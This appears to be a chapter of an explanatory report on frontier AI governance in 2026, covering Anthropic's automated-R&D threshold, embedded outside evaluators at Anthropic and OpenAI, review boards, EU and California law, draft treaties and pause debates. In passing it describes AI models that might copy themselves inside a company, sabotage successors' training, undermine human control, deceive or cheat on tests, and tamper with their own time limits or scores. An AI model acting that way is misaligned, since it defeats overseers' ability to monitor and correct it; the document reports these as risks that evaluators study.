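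In early November Anthropic told investors that it might soon cross the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with a report on Claude Mythos 5.2 from the day before, in which the company said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the report was about one model, while the later decision was based on the overall rate of progress and what Anthropic expected from future models.

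Others thought Anthropic might have crossed the early warning threshold earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had crossed it, a few days before the company said so. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation.

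That investigation gave the best public estimate of the pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, so even with unusually good access, METR could not say for certain whether the company's pace had doubled.

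If the July models had crossed the line, Anthropic recognised it almost four months late. Its policy at the time did not require it to stop. Crossing a level without the matching safeguards would have led to a pause under the 2023 rules, but under the 2026 rules it leads to more reporting and outside review, and to a delay only in the two situations described above.

### Outside evaluators move in

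Outsiders used to test a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is not enough. A model with bad goals might start running copies of itself inside the company, or interfere with the training of its successor, long before its release. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models and how it responds when one misbehaves, which testing the model alone cannot reveal. Apollo cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, that arose much too early in development for such tests to catch.

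Outside evaluators' access to developers' models improved in stages during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial in February and March in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning text.

Later in the year, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August report under more limited terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing.

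In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave up its veto over the team's reports but kept the right to remove certain sensitive information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools.

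METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first big result of this arrangement, freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a sensible concern that a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help other developers speed up their own work and make the race faster. However, readers now have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR could at least disclose that evidence was missing and describe some of it in general terms, which is better than having to pretend that the published evidence was complete.

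In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine people's control over them or their successors. The team will look at training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

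OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups but argued that the arrangement did not meet Altman's promise. Six weeks is probably long enough to find weak tests, but much too short to follow a model from the start of training to its use in research, which is where Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise.

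### Review boards

An evaluator can warn a company about a run but cannot forbid it. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox suggested giving that power to research review boards, like those universities already use to examine medical and psychological experiments on people before they begin. A board of AI experts would decide whether a project was ordinary narrow AI or might lead to AGI. It could then supervise the project, limit its funding or ban some or all of it, while encouraging work on safety.

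The board would have had trouble identifying the projects that mattered. In the same year, a neural network called AlexNet easily won a contest in recognising objects in photographs. It was narrow AI by Yampolskiy and Fox's standard, so the board would presumably have approved it. But its success persuaded many researchers to train large neural networks on powerful graphics chips, which led within a decade to the language models people now worry about. A medical board usually knows which patients might be harmed and has results from earlier trials, while an AI board would have to predict where a whole line of research was going.

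A board could do better at the simpler task of checking how programs are contained. Many of the programs that caused trouble in tests controlled their own time limits or scores. Experts who read the plans could have asked for a proper sandbox without any theory of AGI. That would have taken researchers a little time and money, and it might have prevented most of the damage in the published cases.

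### Laws and drafts

European law requires companies to assess the risks of powerful models, but leaves the first judgement to them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to define levels of risk, run tests at set points during development and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must consider loss of control over AI, dangerous weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also report to the EU's AI Office. The act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

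A threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is a reasonable way to decide who has to do careful tests, because developers know roughly how much compute a run will use before it begins. No test of ability has this advantage. But a clever design might be dangerous below the threshold, and a wasteful one might be harmless above it, so the threshold makes sense only if nobody treats a model as safe just because it is smaller.

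California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses more on what happens inside companies. Its main duties apply to developers with over 500 million dollars in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. They can be fined up to a million dollars for a violation, a small sum for such companies, and the law does not let the state forbid a training run.

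GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and Europe. In California, a company mainly has to obey rules it wrote itself, and it may weaken them if it publishes the change and explains why.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft of an American law, would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Developers would be liable for unintended harm that their models did to outsiders. The government could also require limits on how fast models' abilities grow.

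Such a speed limit addresses the dilemma more directly than a test before release, since it keeps each step small enough for people to examine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) that the company was preparing a policy proposal on the subject. Regulators would still need a way to measure the pace of development. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and a company accused of breaking a limit of 2 would cite the lower figure.

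Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. With the numbers in Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow 27-fold in that time at the normal pace and 729-fold at double the pace. A legislature that waits for clear proof of acceleration may therefore be writing rules for systems several generations old.

### Agreements to slow down

A company or country that slows down alone may lose its place to another. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty to deal with this problem. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitored those above 10²². Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, around 20 times the limit. Countries would register any cluster with more computing power than 16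 Nvidia H100 chips, and inspectors would check how people used these clusters.

A fixed limit on calculations gets weaker as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, after three years a run at the limit achieves what used to take 2.7 × 10²⁵ calculations, more than GPT-4's training took. MIRI's draft treaty therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to enforce. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a better algorithm may begin as an idea on a whiteboard, whereas inspectors can count chips, which only a few companies know how to make.

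In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a milder measure, giving the world the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

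The hard part of an agreement to pause training is verifying that everyone has stopped. Anthropic pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment with many ordinary purposes. Anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have built inspection systems for other weapons and technologies, but this took decades. One laboratory could pause on its own immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change who was in front.

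Amodei took a firmer position in November, calling a pause infeasible and undesirable. He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also thought AI would bring great benefits and that people could build it safely, and said the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His rejection of a pause is hard to reconcile with the wish expressed in June for an option to pause, unless he was thinking of a longer or less conditional pause. He still wanted developers to go slowly enough to manage the risks.

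Delay can lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people alive would kill about 1,300 times as many. The delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of the catastrophe by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Anyone who takes the danger seriously will consider that a small reduction, so most of the disagreement is about whether a pause would lower the risk at all. A pause might raise the risk if it let a more careless developer take the lead.

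### The agency that asked researchers to stop

In December 2026, the US National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their research into weaknesses in cryptography, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. Around the same time, both companies announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it.

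This was a much easier case than a general pause. The agency had only two companies to persuade, the subject was narrow, and a discovery had already shown the danger, so the agency did not have to guess where the dangerous level was. Even so, the companies announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

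Limiting such work makes sense because somebody could steal any new attack on a real cipher, and people need time to replace the systems it threatens. But the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that researchers should disclose their findings carefully without slowing their research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others are close behind, a pause gives them time to find the same attacks before defenders know which ciphers to replace.

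A pause in cryptography research would also not stop companies from training their models to be better at mathematics. The weaknesses in the ciphers were mathematical, so the next model would probably be better at breaking ciphers even if companies had told their staff not to use models for that.
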